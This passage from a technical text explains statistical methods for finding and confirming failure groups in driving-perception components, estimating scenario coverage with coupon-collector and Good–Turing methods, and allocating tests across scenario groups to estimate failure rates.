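Even if membership does not depend on the outcome, the worst group in a long list may be an accident. Suppose engineers divide 5,000 test images into 100 groups of 50, and the detector's true failure rate is 5% in every one. On average, a group has 2.5 failures. The chance that a particular group has seven or more, which is an observed rate of at least 14%, is about 1.2%. The chance that at least one of the 100 groups does is

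1 − (1 − 0.0118)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

An engineer who looks for the worst group has about a 70% chance of finding one that appears to fail nearly three times as often as the rest, even though all the groups have the same true failure rate. The engineer will also easily find an explanation for the apparent difference, since any 50 similar images have something in common.

Small groups and long lists make this worse. With ten images per group and a true failure rate of 20% everywhere, about 12% of the groups would show a rate of 40% or more. Among 1,000 separate groups, that is about 120 false alarms. HiBug2 accepts groups of ten images and a difference of 0.2, so some of its thousands of failure groups may be accidents of this kind. (Its overlapping groups and its continuous score for object detection prevent a direct calculation.)

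Engineers can guard against these accidents, and against misleading descriptions, by checking each hypothesis on data that had no part in suggesting it.

1. They look for failure groups in one data set and keep other drives aside.
2. They write down the suspected condition in words, precisely enough for two people to agree on which images fit. "Pedestrian holding an open umbrella at night" is better than "bad visibility".
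3. They decide how many new examples they need and what difference in failure rate would matter.
4. They collect fresh examples of the whole condition. Whoever selects them should not know which ones the detector got wrong.
5. They run the detector and compare its failure rate with the rate on other fresh images.

Step 2 is essential for groups that depend on outcomes. If engineers instead apply InfEmbed's grouping to the new data, the method will again use each input's error to assign it to a group. It can then put new failures in the same group, which would seem to confirm the group even if the condition people thought it represented is harmless.

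The fresh sample also has to be large enough. If the true failure rate for umbrellas at night is 14%, a sample of 50 has only about a 56% chance of showing at least seven failures again. If engineers instead used 300 images and required at least 27 failures to confirm the problem, they would have less than a 1% chance of confirming it when the true rate is 5%, and less than a 1% chance of dismissing it when the true rate is 14%. If they check dozens of hypotheses, they also need a stricter threshold.

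### A confirmation test for a language model

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried a similar procedure on a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave it 160 questions about codes hidden in linked tables, using half for discovery and half for confirmation. In advance, they chose ten yes-or-no properties of the questions as possible explanations for its errors.

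Their method, JANUS, shuffles the yes and no values of a property among the questions. This makes a decoy that has the same group sizes but no connection to the errors. For any limit on the difference in error rates, JANUS estimates the proportion of false findings as

(L/K) × D / max(1, R)

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D are the numbers of real properties and decoys that exceed the limit. If six of ten properties and eight of 200 decoys exceed it, chance alone should produce about 0.4 findings among the real properties, so the estimate is 0.4/6, or 7%. JANUS uses the lowest limit that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then requires a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on the confirmation questions.

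JANUS confirmed six properties. The clearest was needing a long chain of lookups. The model failed on 65% of the questions with this property and 7.5% of the others. The difference in failure rate was 67 percentage points in the discovery questions but 48 in the confirmation questions, so the effect was real but the first estimate was probably too high. Four of the other findings were variations on the same weakness, which resembles the problem of counting one cause as several faults.

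The researchers had built the long chains into the questions, so this result was more a check of the method than a discovery. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing. To measure false reports, the researchers shuffled the errors so that no property could explain them. For one benchmark, JANUS then selected at least one property in 23% of runs before the confirmation step and 8.5% after it. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, the rates were 4.6% before and 1.4% after. The confirmation step therefore reduced false reports for both methods, but engineers have little reason to prefer JANUS's decoys to the standard correction.

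It also made real problems easy to miss. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 5 to 15 percentage points in less than 10% of runs. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it in 80% of runs. A hypothesis that fails such a test is unproven, and with a small sample it may well be true. In safety work, engineers should keep a severe but unconfirmed hypothesis on the list and collect more data.

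### Failures hidden in a good group

A group with a low failure rate can also hide a smaller group in which the component always fails. Suppose a detector misses 20 pedestrians in a group of 1,000 images of daytime crossings. If this 2% failure rate equals the overall rate, the group does not meet the formal definition of a failure group. But those 20 pedestrians could be all the wheelchair users in the images, in which case the detector is systematically missing wheelchair users rather than making occasional errors.

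Looking at a few members of the group will probably not reveal this. A random sample of 20 images has about a 67% chance of including no failures, and a sample of five, the number often used to name a cluster, has about a 90% chance. Engineers should look at the failures in every large group, even one that passes, and compare them with successes from the same group.

Searching for smaller groups can help, but the search settings may exclude the groups that matter. Wang and colleagues searched ImageNet with InfEmbed, which split groups repeatedly until it found groups of at least 25 images with an accuracy of 40% or less. A group containing only the 20 wheelchair users would be too small to meet that rule. It would be large enough for HiBug2, which has a minimum of ten images, but HiBug2 could find it only if the list of attributes includes wheelchairs.

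With a lower minimum size, the search selects more groups that fail often only by chance, but a few new examples are enough to confirm a subgroup that always fails. If the detector really missed only 2% of wheelchair users, the chance that it would miss five new ones in independent scenes would be 0.02⁵, or about three in a billion. Five new misses would therefore be strong evidence even after a search through a million possible groups. Confirming that a group fails 4% of the time instead of 2% is much harder and takes well over a thousand new images.

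The minimum group size should be smaller for higher failure rates. Engineers can ignore a group of ten examples with two failures until more data arrive, but they should follow up a group of ten if the component failed on all of them. Any new examples must show different people, places and drives.

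## Claiming that every kind of scenario has been seen

A search for failure groups works only on recorded scenarios. To claim coverage, engineers also have to rule out, or at least limit, unrecorded ones. Companies have no agreed way to do this. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of how several companies test automated driving, found that engineers keep adding road data and generated scenarios to their collections. The engineers did not report an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

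A sample gives some statistical evidence about what it lacks. If the last thousand scenes all belonged to familiar groups, a common kind of scene is unlikely to be missing. The strength of this evidence depends on who defined the groups and how many there are.

### The coupon-collector test

Hauer and colleagues treat scenario types like collectable pictures of football players. A collector who knows how common each picture is can calculate how many to buy for a good chance of completing the set. Engineers don't know the full set of scenario types, so their test adds an imaginary type.

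1. Sort the recorded scenarios into types and calculate each type's share.
2. Add a hypothetical unseen type with probability p, and scale the other shares down so that the total is still 1.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every type has appeared, including the hypothetical one. Repeat this many times.
4. Find the sample size S at which a chosen proportion τ of the simulated collections, say 95%, is complete.
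5. If the engineers have recorded more than S scenarios and found no new type, they call the list complete for types with a probability of at least p.

When the hypothetical type is much rarer than all the known ones, the known types will almost certainly appear while the collector is waiting for it. The calculation then needs only one category. A random scenario misses the hypothetical type with probability 1 − p, so n independent scenarios all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − τ and solving for n gives

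n = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 and τ = 0.95, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005 = 2,994.2, so engineers need 2,995 scenarios. The number is roughly 3/p for τ = 0.95 and 4.6/p for τ = 0.99.

If several types are rare, the sample has to contain all of them. For types with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that n scenarios include every type is very nearly

(1 − e^(−p₁n)) × (1 − e^(−p₂n)) × …

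Hauer and colleagues ran their simulation on four lists of scenario types. The list with six types came from American driving data, and the other three were invented. The table compares their results for τ = 0.95 with those from the one-category formula.

| Known types | Rarest known type | S for p = 0.001 | S for p = 0.0001 | S for p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-category formula | – | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
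| 15 (motorway) | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45 (motorway) | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6 (city) | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30 (city) | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

Most of the results are within about 2% of the formula. The two motorway results for p = 0.00001 are 11% too high. The known types are all far more common than that, so they cannot explain the difference. Both results fit a probability of 0.000009 almost exactly, so the simulation may have used a slightly wrong input.

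The list with 30 types is the exception. At p = 0.001, it requires 46,007 scenarios, about 15 times as many as the list with 45 types, because some of its known types are rarer than the hypothetical one and the simulated collector must find those too. By the product formula, five known types with a probability of 0.0001 each would require almost exactly this number.

Hauer and colleagues conclude that the number of known types does not seem to matter and the rarest type mostly determines the result. In their example, 50,000 recorded motorway scenarios with 45 types are enough for p = 0.0001 at 99%, which requires 46,561, but not for p = 0.00001, which requires 512,982.

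### How one small cluster changes the result

In their 2025 study of completeness, Roßberg and colleagues applied this test to clusters instead of hand-made types, using the highD motorway recordings. Each scenario lasts three seconds and contains the positions and speeds of one target vehicle and up to eight neighbours. They selected about equal numbers of scenarios in which the target vehicle then keeps its lane, moves left or moves right, giving 9,841 for training and 4,217 for testing.

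They grouped the scenarios by vector quantisation, using a procedure that pulls rarely used codes towards the data. Another part of the network learned to predict the target vehicle's next manoeuvre. They trained versions with 64, 128 and 256 codes, and the largest used 253 of its codes.

Roßberg and colleagues measured purity by the entropy of the predicted next manoeuvre in each category. An entropy of 0 means a category contains only one manoeuvre, and 1.585 means it contains all three in equal proportions. The table gives the average entropy over the categories, followed by the sample sizes that the coupon-collector test requires at τ = 0.95.

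| Categories | Entropy, training data | Entropy, test data | S for p = 0.001 | S for p = 0.0001 | S for p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.042 | 0.56 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 0.021 | 0.53 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 0.004 | 0.35 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The categories are much less pure on new data. With 64 categories, the purity on training data is equivalent to a mixture of 99.5% one manoeuvre and 0.5% another, compared with about 87% and 13% on test data. Using more categories improves purity, but the network predicted test vehicles' next manoeuvre correctly about 86% to 87% of the time in all three versions. Roßberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have no reliable measure for choosing the number of categories.

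The number of categories decides the outcome of the test, even when the recordings and the motorway traffic stay the same. With 64 categories, the test requires 3,853 training scenarios, and the data set has 9,841, so it counts as complete at p = 0.001. With 128 categories, the test requires 29,986 scenarios, about three times as many as the data set has, so it fails.

A single scenario could cause this difference. Suppose that one of the 128 categories has only one member. Its estimated probability is 1/9,841, and the one-category formula gives

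n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/9,841) ≈ 29,480

Scaling the shares to include the hypothetical type raises this to about 29,500, which is within 2% of the reported 29,986. This is an inference from the totals, but the other results support it. If the version with 253 categories has two such single-member categories, the product formula gives about 36,200 for p = 0.001 and 40,400 for p = 0.0001, compared with the 35,773 and 39,144 that Roßberg and colleagues report. For 64 categories, a smallest category with nine members would explain the figure of 3,853.

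The number of scenario types has no effect by itself, but finer clustering tends to produce smaller clusters, and the smallest cluster then determines the result. This resolves the contradiction that Roßberg and colleagues see with Hauer's finding that the number of types does not matter. They recommend using as few categories as possible, as long as dissimilar scenarios stay separate, to keep the data requirement low. In a safety argument, this recommendation would also give developers an incentive to merge inconvenient groups.

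### Does a sufficient sample support the claim?

The test requires the simulated collector to find every known category again from scratch. The engineers already have an example of each, so this requirement is irrelevant to whether an unknown category exists. At τ = 0.95, finding a category with k members among R recordings takes a sample of about 3R/k, which is 3R for one member and 1.5R for two. Any data set with a category that small therefore fails the test, even if it contains a million scenarios.

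The calculation is much simpler without the known categories. If an unseen category has a probability of 0.001, the chance that none of 9,841 independent scenarios belongs to it is 0.999⁹⁸⁴¹, or about one in 19,000, whether there are 64, 128 or 253 known categories.

However, that is the chance for one particular category, and a coverage claim concerns all of them. Suppose there are 20 unseen categories with a probability of 0.001 each. A sample of 2,995 scenarios has a 5% chance of missing any given one, but about a 64% chance of missing at least one of the 20. Engineers can allow for this without knowing how many categories exist. Since probabilities add up to 1, at most 1,000 categories can have a probability of 0.001 or more, so the chance of missing at least one of them is no greater than

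1,000 × 0.999ⁿ

This falls below 5% at 9,899 scenarios. By this standard, the 9,841 scenarios are slightly too few to support a claim about every category above 0.001. The coupon-collector test requires less than half as many with 64 categories and three times as many with 128.

The confidence level τ is the probability that the sample would include a further type above the threshold if one existed. Hauer and colleagues instead interpret τ = 99% as a 99% probability that no such type exists. If engineers expanding into a new city initially thought an unseen type was 90% likely, not finding one in a sample that had a 99% chance of revealing it would lower that probability to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%.

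#### Rare kinds add up

Many kinds below the threshold can together make up a large part of operation. If 90% of street scenes belong to common kinds and the other 10% are spread evenly over 2,000 rare ones, each rare kind has a probability of 0.00005. A sample of 9,841 scenes would miss each rare kind with a probability of 61%. About 1,220 kinds would remain unseen, and together they would account for 6.1% of operation. A claim that the data include every kind with a probability above 0.001 would still be true.

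Hauer and colleagues say that p is difficult to choose in advance. The size of the fleet should influence the choice. If 10,000 cars each meet 100 scenes with pedestrians a day, a kind of scene with a probability of 0.00001 occurs ten times a day. Whether that matters depends on how the detector handles such a scene, which nobody knows before seeing an example.

#### An algorithm that cannot find anything new

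Step 5 of the test requires that no new type has appeared. Roßberg's method can never report a new type because it assigns every scenario to the nearest code. It would put a car driving the wrong way along the motorway in whichever of the 64 categories came closest, and the list would still look complete.

The coupon-collector test also does not account for how well the decoder rebuilds the scenarios. For all three versions, the error is about 11 times higher on the test data than on the training data. Part of this gap may be ordinary overfitting, where a network fits its training examples too closely, but it also means that the codes describe new scenarios rather poorly, even those from the same collection of recordings. An assignment rule with a rejection threshold would flag at least some of the poorly described scenarios as candidates for new categories.

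Even with such a rule, the first snowfall of winter would not create a new category unless it changed how people drove, because the scenarios contain only positions and speeds.

#### The sample and the road

Both the simulation and the formulas assume that each scenario is an independent draw from real operation, as Hauer and colleagues state. The highD scenarios may not be independent, because they come from six filmed locations and two cars driving side by side can appear in each other's scenarios. If the 9,841 scenarios contain only as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the chance of missing a kind of scenario that has a probability of 0.001 rises from 0.005% to 37%.

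Roßberg's selection by manoeuvre also means that the category shares are not an operational profile. Lane changes make up about two thirds of the selected scenarios. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, searched the same recordings for ten categories of scenario, and the two in which the car under study changes lanes account for only about 1% of what they found. (The categories overlap and leave out some lane changes, so this is a rough comparison.)

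Suppose lane keeping is 99% of operation but only a third of the data. A lane-keeping situation that makes up 0.1% of operation then makes up only 0.034% of the data. The chance that 9,841 scenarios miss it is 3.6%, about 700 times the figure calculated for an unselected sample. Balancing the data is sensible for training a network, but engineers have to undo it before estimating coverage.

A larger sample cannot make up for places where nobody recorded. Hauer and colleagues point out that more recordings from flat country are unlikely to reveal mountain scenarios. If 5% of a car's driving will be on mountain roads, the recordings could grow from ten thousand scenes to ten million without providing any information about that 5%. The formulas would give an ever lower chance of having missed a scenario, but that estimate would hold only for flat country.

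### Estimating the share of operation that is still unseen

The coupon-collector test asks for an assumed probability. The *Good–Turing estimate* instead uses the data to estimate the total probability of everything unseen. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's attempts to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. If f₁ is the number of categories with exactly one member in a sample of n, the estimate is

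unseen probability ≈ f₁ / n

Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the formula by leaving out one recording at a time. They treat each recorded scene in turn as the next scene the car will meet. That scene counts as new if it is the only recording in its category, so the fraction of recordings that count as new is f₁/n.

In the example with 2,000 rare kinds, about 602 would appear exactly once among the 9,841 scenes. The estimated unseen share is therefore 602/9,841, or 6.1%, which matches the true share. The estimate thus reveals the problem that a threshold of 0.001 misses.

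However, it gives only a total. An unseen share of 0.1% could be one kind of scene with a probability of 0.001 or a hundred kinds with a probability of 0.00001 each, and a safety engineer would respond differently to these two cases. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* notes that most existing results have this limitation.

Small estimates also need care. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n, even for independent samples. With 9,841 scenarios, the typical error in the worst case is about 0.8 percentage points. An estimate of 6.1% is still informative, but an estimate of 0.01% does not by itself establish that only one scene in 10,000 will be new.

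#### Repeated scenes look like coverage

Consecutive recordings are a bigger problem. Suppose a city has 10,000 equally common kinds of scene. A camera takes 1,000 frames, each with a 10% chance of showing a new random scene and otherwise repeating the previous one. The recording then contains only about 100 kinds, so 99% of operation is unseen. A kind appears in just one frame only if the scene changes both before and after that frame, which happens for about 1% of frames. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is therefore about 1% instead of 99%.

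Pananjady and colleagues prove that this error need not disappear as the recording gets longer. Their WingIt correction leaves out the frame being tested and a window of neighbouring frames, then checks whether that frame's category occurs anywhere else in the recording. The window must be long compared with the time scenes take to become unrelated. The squared error then shrinks roughly in proportion to that time divided by the length of the recording. If scenes remain related for 500 frames, a million frames provide about as much information as 2,000 independent scenes.

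Fleet operators usually know which drive each recording came from, so they can apply the same idea more simply. They leave out one drive at a time and calculate what share of its scenes belong to categories that occur in no other drive.

#### The clustering sets the number of singletons

Whether a recording is alone in its cluster depends on how finely the data is divided. If every recording is its own cluster, the estimated unseen share is 100%, and if all recordings form one cluster, it is zero. The choice of algorithm also affects this estimate.

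With k-means and vector quantisation, the estimate cannot exceed k/n, because at most k categories can have exactly one member. For Roßberg's data this limit is 0.65% with 64 categories and 2.6% with 253. If the true unseen share were 6.1%, as in the example above, none of the three versions could produce an estimate that high.

DBSCAN and HDBSCAN can remove all singletons because they require a minimum group size. If 10,000 recordings include 200 noise points, leaving them out gives an estimate of zero, while counting each as its own category gives 2%. Someone has to look at the 200 recordings and decide which belong together.

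Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how dividing data into finer categories changes the share of operation in categories with fewer than a chosen number of examples. They used 1,533 five-second recordings of two people from wearable motion sensors. Dividing these by activity (such as walking) alone gave 14 categories. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and also adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share rose at each step. Merging categories can only increase the number of examples in each, so the share calculated for merged categories is a lower bound for the finer ones.

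The exact figures are less reliable. Pal and colleagues name their method after Good and Turing, but calculate their results from the observed shares, which give unseen categories a probability of zero. Their data from wearable sensors also overlap, because a new recording starts every 2.5 seconds and neighbouring recordings share half their content. Pal and colleagues found that about 95% of this data set, and of a very different one with 275 hospital admissions, lay in categories with fewer than five examples, which they take as a sign of a general property of machine learning. But they reached 95% for the sensors only after dividing tilt and movement more finely, so the agreement may be due more to how they divided the categories than to any such property.

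Engineers can reduce the influence of the clustering by fitting the groups and the assignment rule on one set of drives and estimating the unseen share on another. If they use the same drives for both, the groups will already have been fitted to the recordings meant to test them. They should also repeat the estimate with several different numbers of groups, using a rejection threshold each time, and report the range of estimates.

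### Checking a list of conditions

Unlike a set of clusters, a list of conditions from the ODD can have empty entries, and this is its main advantage. De Gelder and colleagues cross such a list, which they call tags, with a list of scenario categories. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, their *tag-based coverage* is

coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

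where the sum runs over all combinations and n is the required number of examples. The minimum prevents a thousand examples of one combination from making up for the absence of another.

Suppose the categories are "pedestrian crosses" and "pedestrian waits", the tags are "rain" and "night", and each combination needs ten examples. If the data have 12 crossings in rain, 3 crossings at night, 10 people waiting in rain and none waiting at night, the coverage is (10 + 3 + 10 + 0) / 40, or 57.5%. The empty entry is more useful than the percentage, because an engineer can send a car out at night to fill it.

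For highD, de Gelder and colleagues used ten categories and 18 tags, such as "truck" and "vehicle beside the car on the left". Every combination had at least ten examples, so coverage(10) was 100%. If 100 examples are required, coverage is about 97% based on their counts, mostly because the two lane-change categories have too few examples. The 100% applies only to this list, which has no tags for weather, light or road type, so adding "rain" would probably mean assessing coverage again.

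Even a sensible list can miss combinations of tags, because the measure checks each tag separately. Ten crossings in daytime rain and ten on dry nights fill the entries for both "rain" and "night". Coverage is then 100%, but the data contain no crossing on a rainy night, the pedestrian detector's worst group in the first section. Engineers could add a combined tag, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Mühlenstädt and Bause note that developers usually assess coverage for one factor at a time, or for combinations of at most two or three.

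#### What the list leaves out of the recordings

De Gelder and colleagues also look for recorded events that fall outside the listed categories. Their *time-based coverage* is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one scenario. It was about 75% for highD. In the remaining moments, either no other vehicle matched any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle. Adding a "no vehicle ahead" category would raise the coverage to 100%.

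This fix is reasonable for motorway traffic, but it shows how easy the measure is to satisfy. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of any recording. They therefore also calculate the share of nearby road users who play a main part in some scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this *actor-based coverage* was complete only within 10 metres. At 15 metres it missed some, typically cars in a traffic jam that were in front of the vehicle ahead. Vehicles two lanes away did not play a main part in any category.

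For the pedestrian detector, engineers could similarly check whether every pedestrian in the recordings belongs to a listed category. This might reveal a missing category, such as people getting out of parked cars, but it can't reveal people the sensors failed to record. Such gaps are a particular concern if the engineers rely on the same camera as the detector.

Adding categories raises one kind of measure, because the categories describe more of the recordings, but it tends to lower the other, because each new category adds a row of combinations to fill and is often rare. De Gelder and colleagues leave open what values are high enough. Roßberg and colleagues found the same trade-off with clusters.

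#### Errors in the labels

False labels on recordings can make empty entries look filled. Tools such as SCOUT, which Yildiz and colleagues built to label conflicts automatically, make it practical to check coverage across a whole fleet. But if such a tool wrongly reported one conflict type in 0.1% of 90,000 scenes, a conflict that never occurred would appear to have 90 examples. For rare categories, a person should therefore look at the examples before the entry counts as filled.

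False labels can make coverage look worse as well as better. De Gelder and colleagues note that undetected scenarios lower the measured coverage, so a low score may be due to a fault in the detection software.

The methods answer different questions, and a coverage claim needs more than one of them.

| Method | What engineers learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon-collector calculation | Whether the sample would probably have included a kind with probability p | Whether many rarer kinds exist |
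| Good–Turing estimate | The total probability of unseen kinds in the sampled conditions | What those kinds are, and what happens in places nobody sampled |
| Tag-based coverage | Which listed conditions lack examples | Which conditions are missing from the list |
| Time- and actor-based coverage | Which recorded moments and road users the list does not describe | What nobody recorded |

### What a coverage claim has to state

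To assess a coverage claim, a reviewer needs to know how the kinds of scenario were defined: the features, the distance measure, the version of the partition, and the rule for assigning inputs to groups, including what happens to inputs that fit none. The reviewer also needs to know where and when the sample was recorded, how many separate drives it comes from, and whether anyone selected or balanced the recordings.

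The statistical part should give the threshold p with its confidence level, and the estimated total probability of unseen kinds. It should justify the threshold by the size of the fleet and the harm that an unfamiliar scene could cause. Pal and colleagues suggest a risk-weighted version of their measure, which multiplies each category's probability by a weight for its consequences. Nobody can assign a weight to an unknown category, but the approach can help decide which poorly supported categories to record first.

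Finally, the claim should name the ODD conditions that lack examples and show how the results change with the number of groups. An invented claim for the pedestrian detector might read:

Engineers randomly drew one scene with a pedestrian from each of 10,000 drives made over a year in three German cities. They assigned the scenes to 64 groups fitted on earlier drives, and reviewers sorted the scenes that fitted no group into new kinds. If the drives are independent, the chance that the sample misses at least one kind with a probability of 0.1% or more is below 5%. Twenty kinds occurred once, so unseen kinds make up an estimated 0.2% of such scenes in these cities. With 128 groups instead of 64, the estimate is 0.45%. The sample contains no pedestrians in fog at night, although the ODD includes this condition.

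The claim does not cover a fourth city or whether the detector has passed enough tests in each group. The engineers should also record the missing fog at night on purpose instead of waiting for it to appear in more random drives. If it makes up 0.01% of scenes with pedestrians, another 10,000 drives would have a 37% chance of containing none. The engineers must keep these recordings out of the Good–Turing estimate, because they are not a random sample of operation.

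## Spreading tests over groups and estimating failure rates

Once engineers have a list of scenario groups, they must decide how many tests to run in each. The number depends on whether they want to find failures or estimate how often the component will fail on the road.

### Partition testing against random testing

In *partition testing*, testers divide the possible inputs into groups and take some tests from each. In *random testing*, they draw tests from all inputs and ignore the groups. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute over these methods to two textbooks from the 1970s. One described random testing as probably the poorest method, and the other recommended it for the final tests of a program.

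Researchers usually compare the methods by the chance of finding at least one failure. If the overall failure rate is p, then n random tests find one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n₁ tests in a group with failure rate p₁, n₂ in a group with failure rate p₂ and so on, the probability is

1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂ × …

Duran and Ntafos (1984) compared random and partition testing by simulation. One case had 25 groups with one test in each. Each group had a 2% chance of failing almost always and otherwise failed less than 4.9% of the time. Partition testing did only slightly better, even though groups this uniform should suit it. On average, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, so random testing could be the better choice if dividing the inputs takes much effort.

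Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result hard to believe and varied the settings. Random testing remained at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation of the original model. The gap widened only when they made the failure-prone groups rare in operation. In one such simulation, partition testing had a 0.71 probability of finding a failure, compared with 0.48 for random testing. They concluded that partition testing gains its advantage by testing more heavily where failures are likely, and that it matters much less whether the groups are uniform.

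The table gives the chance that 100 tests will find at least one failure for each of two pedestrian detectors, both of which fail on 0.38% of images.

| Where the failures are | Random | Proportional (90 daylight, 9 dry night, 1 rainy night) | Equal (33, 33, 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first section, with 20% on rainy nights | 31.7% | 33.2% | over 99.9% |
| All in daylight, at 0.42% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 13.0% |

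Equal allocation is almost certain to expose the weakness on rainy nights. If the failures are all in daylight, it wastes two thirds of the tests and does much worse than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng (1991) studied when such reversals happen in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*. According to Chen, Tse and Yu's summary of their result, a good partition gathers the failures into at least one group with a high failure rate, but a poor one can make partition testing many times weaker than random testing.

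Proportional allocation avoids that risk. Chen, Tse and Yu report a proof that it is the only allocation that never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures lie. They measure a group by its number of possible inputs, but the same mathematics applies to its share of operation. When the tests don't divide evenly, testers can give every group one test, then repeatedly add a test to the group with the fewest relative to its size. For the detector, this procedure also gives 90, 9 and 1.

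The guarantee is useful, but the gain is usually small. In an experiment on programs with planted errors, a refined form of proportional allocation improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best. Chen, Tse and Yu recommend proportional allocation for testers who know nothing about where the failures are, but safety engineers generally have some idea. Hamlet and Taylor suggest concentrating tests on suspicious parts of a program, such as those with a history of failures or a late design change. For a detector, the equivalent would be scenario groups with few training images or groups in which the previous version failed.

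Later work found more support for partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) showed that earlier comparisons had favoured random testing by treating the groups' failure rates as known. Suppose there are two equally large groups, and each independently has a 50% chance of always failing and a 50% chance of never failing. One test in each group finds a failure 75% of the time. Two random tests land in the same group half the time, where the second adds nothing, so they find a failure only 62.5% of the time. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also rejects some earlier conclusions against partition testing as incorrect.

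Dickinson, Leon and Podgurski (2001), in *Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, clustered records of how a program had run and chose runs to check from the clusters. Their results suggest that this method finds failures more effectively than simple random sampling.

The number of failures a test team finds doesn't show which method makes a product safer, because many of those failures may hardly matter. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) therefore compares methods by how often the program fails after its developers have repaired what the tests revealed. One team might remove three weaknesses that each cause one failure per million images. Another might remove only the weakness on rainy nights, which causes 2,000 per million, and deliver a far more reliable detector. This measure includes only how often a weakness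 causes failures, so a safety team would also have to consider how much harm each failure can do.

### Combining the groups' failure rates

Groups are more clearly useful for estimating an overall failure rate. Podgurski and colleagues used clusters of recorded program runs for this purpose in 1999. They treated the clusters as *strata* (groups sampled separately) so that people would have to check fewer runs by hand. Engineers testing a pedestrian detector have the same motive, because someone has to mark the pedestrians in every test image.

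If group h makes up a share W_h of operation, and the detector fails f_h times in n_h tests there, the stratified estimate of the overall failure rate is

p̂ = Σ W_h × f_h / n_h

Its variance is

Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h) / n_h

where p_h is the true failure rate in the group. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth. With the first section's figures and 1,000 tests, it depends on the allocation as follows.

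| Allocation | Daylight | Dry night | Rainy night | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | about 900 | about 90 | about 10 | 0.195 |
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 0.184 |
| Equal | 333 | 333 | 334 | 0.165 |
| Optimal | 687 | 216 | 97 | 0.131 |

The optimal allocation makes n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), so it assigns more tests to groups that are common or whose outcomes vary a lot. Random sampling would need about 2,210 tests to be as precise.

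Engineers have to apply the weights when they read the results. If the optimal allocation gives 1 failure in daylight, 2 on dry nights and 19 on rainy nights, the detector has failed 22 times in 1,000 tests. The overall rate is nevertheless 0.41%, not 2.2%:

0.90 × 1/687 + 0.09 × 2/216 + 0.01 × 19/97 = 0.0041

Proportional allocation gives a more precise estimate than random sampling only to the extent that failure rates differ between groups, so clusters unrelated to failures bring no gain. With just two groups, day and night, the standard error would be 0.193 points under proportional allocation and 0.143 under optimal allocation. A poor partition would still give an unbiased estimate, but engineers would need more tests to reach the same precision.

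To find the optimal allocation, engineers need the failure rates that they are trying to measure. A rough guess is often good enough. If they believed that the detector failed on 0.01% of daylight images instead of 0.1%, they would run 410, 408 and 182 tests, and the standard error would be 0.150 points. Relying on a small pilot test is riskier. A pilot of 100 daylight images has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the formula would then assign no further tests to daylight, which makes up 90% of operation. Engineers should therefore set a minimum number of tests for every group.

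For the same reason, they can't simply put the observed rates into the variance formula. Even 687 daylight tests have a 50% chance of showing no failures. The calculated variance for daylight would then be zero, although the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.43% at 95% confidence.

To estimate a group's failure rate, engineers also have to draw its tests at random from operation. They must not use the detector's outcome to assign inputs to groups, which is what Domino does. *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* (Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt, 2021) argues that a good test targets a suspected fault, and recommends searching each scenario type in simulation for its most critical case, such as the smallest gap between two cars. This is a sensible way to find failures, but not to estimate how often they occur. If engineers search rainy nights for the hardest scenes and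 the detector fails in 60% of them, its failure rate on ordinary rainy nights could be much lower.

### Errors in the operational profile

The weights W_h come from the operational profile, and an error in them can be much larger than the standard error. Suppose rainy nights really make up 3% of operation, and daylight only 88%. The overall failure rate is then

0.88 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.0078

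or about 0.78%, twice the 0.38% that engineers would calculate with the old shares. The difference is three times the standard error of the optimal allocation. Running a million tests would not reduce it, because all the tests would go into the same wrong sum.

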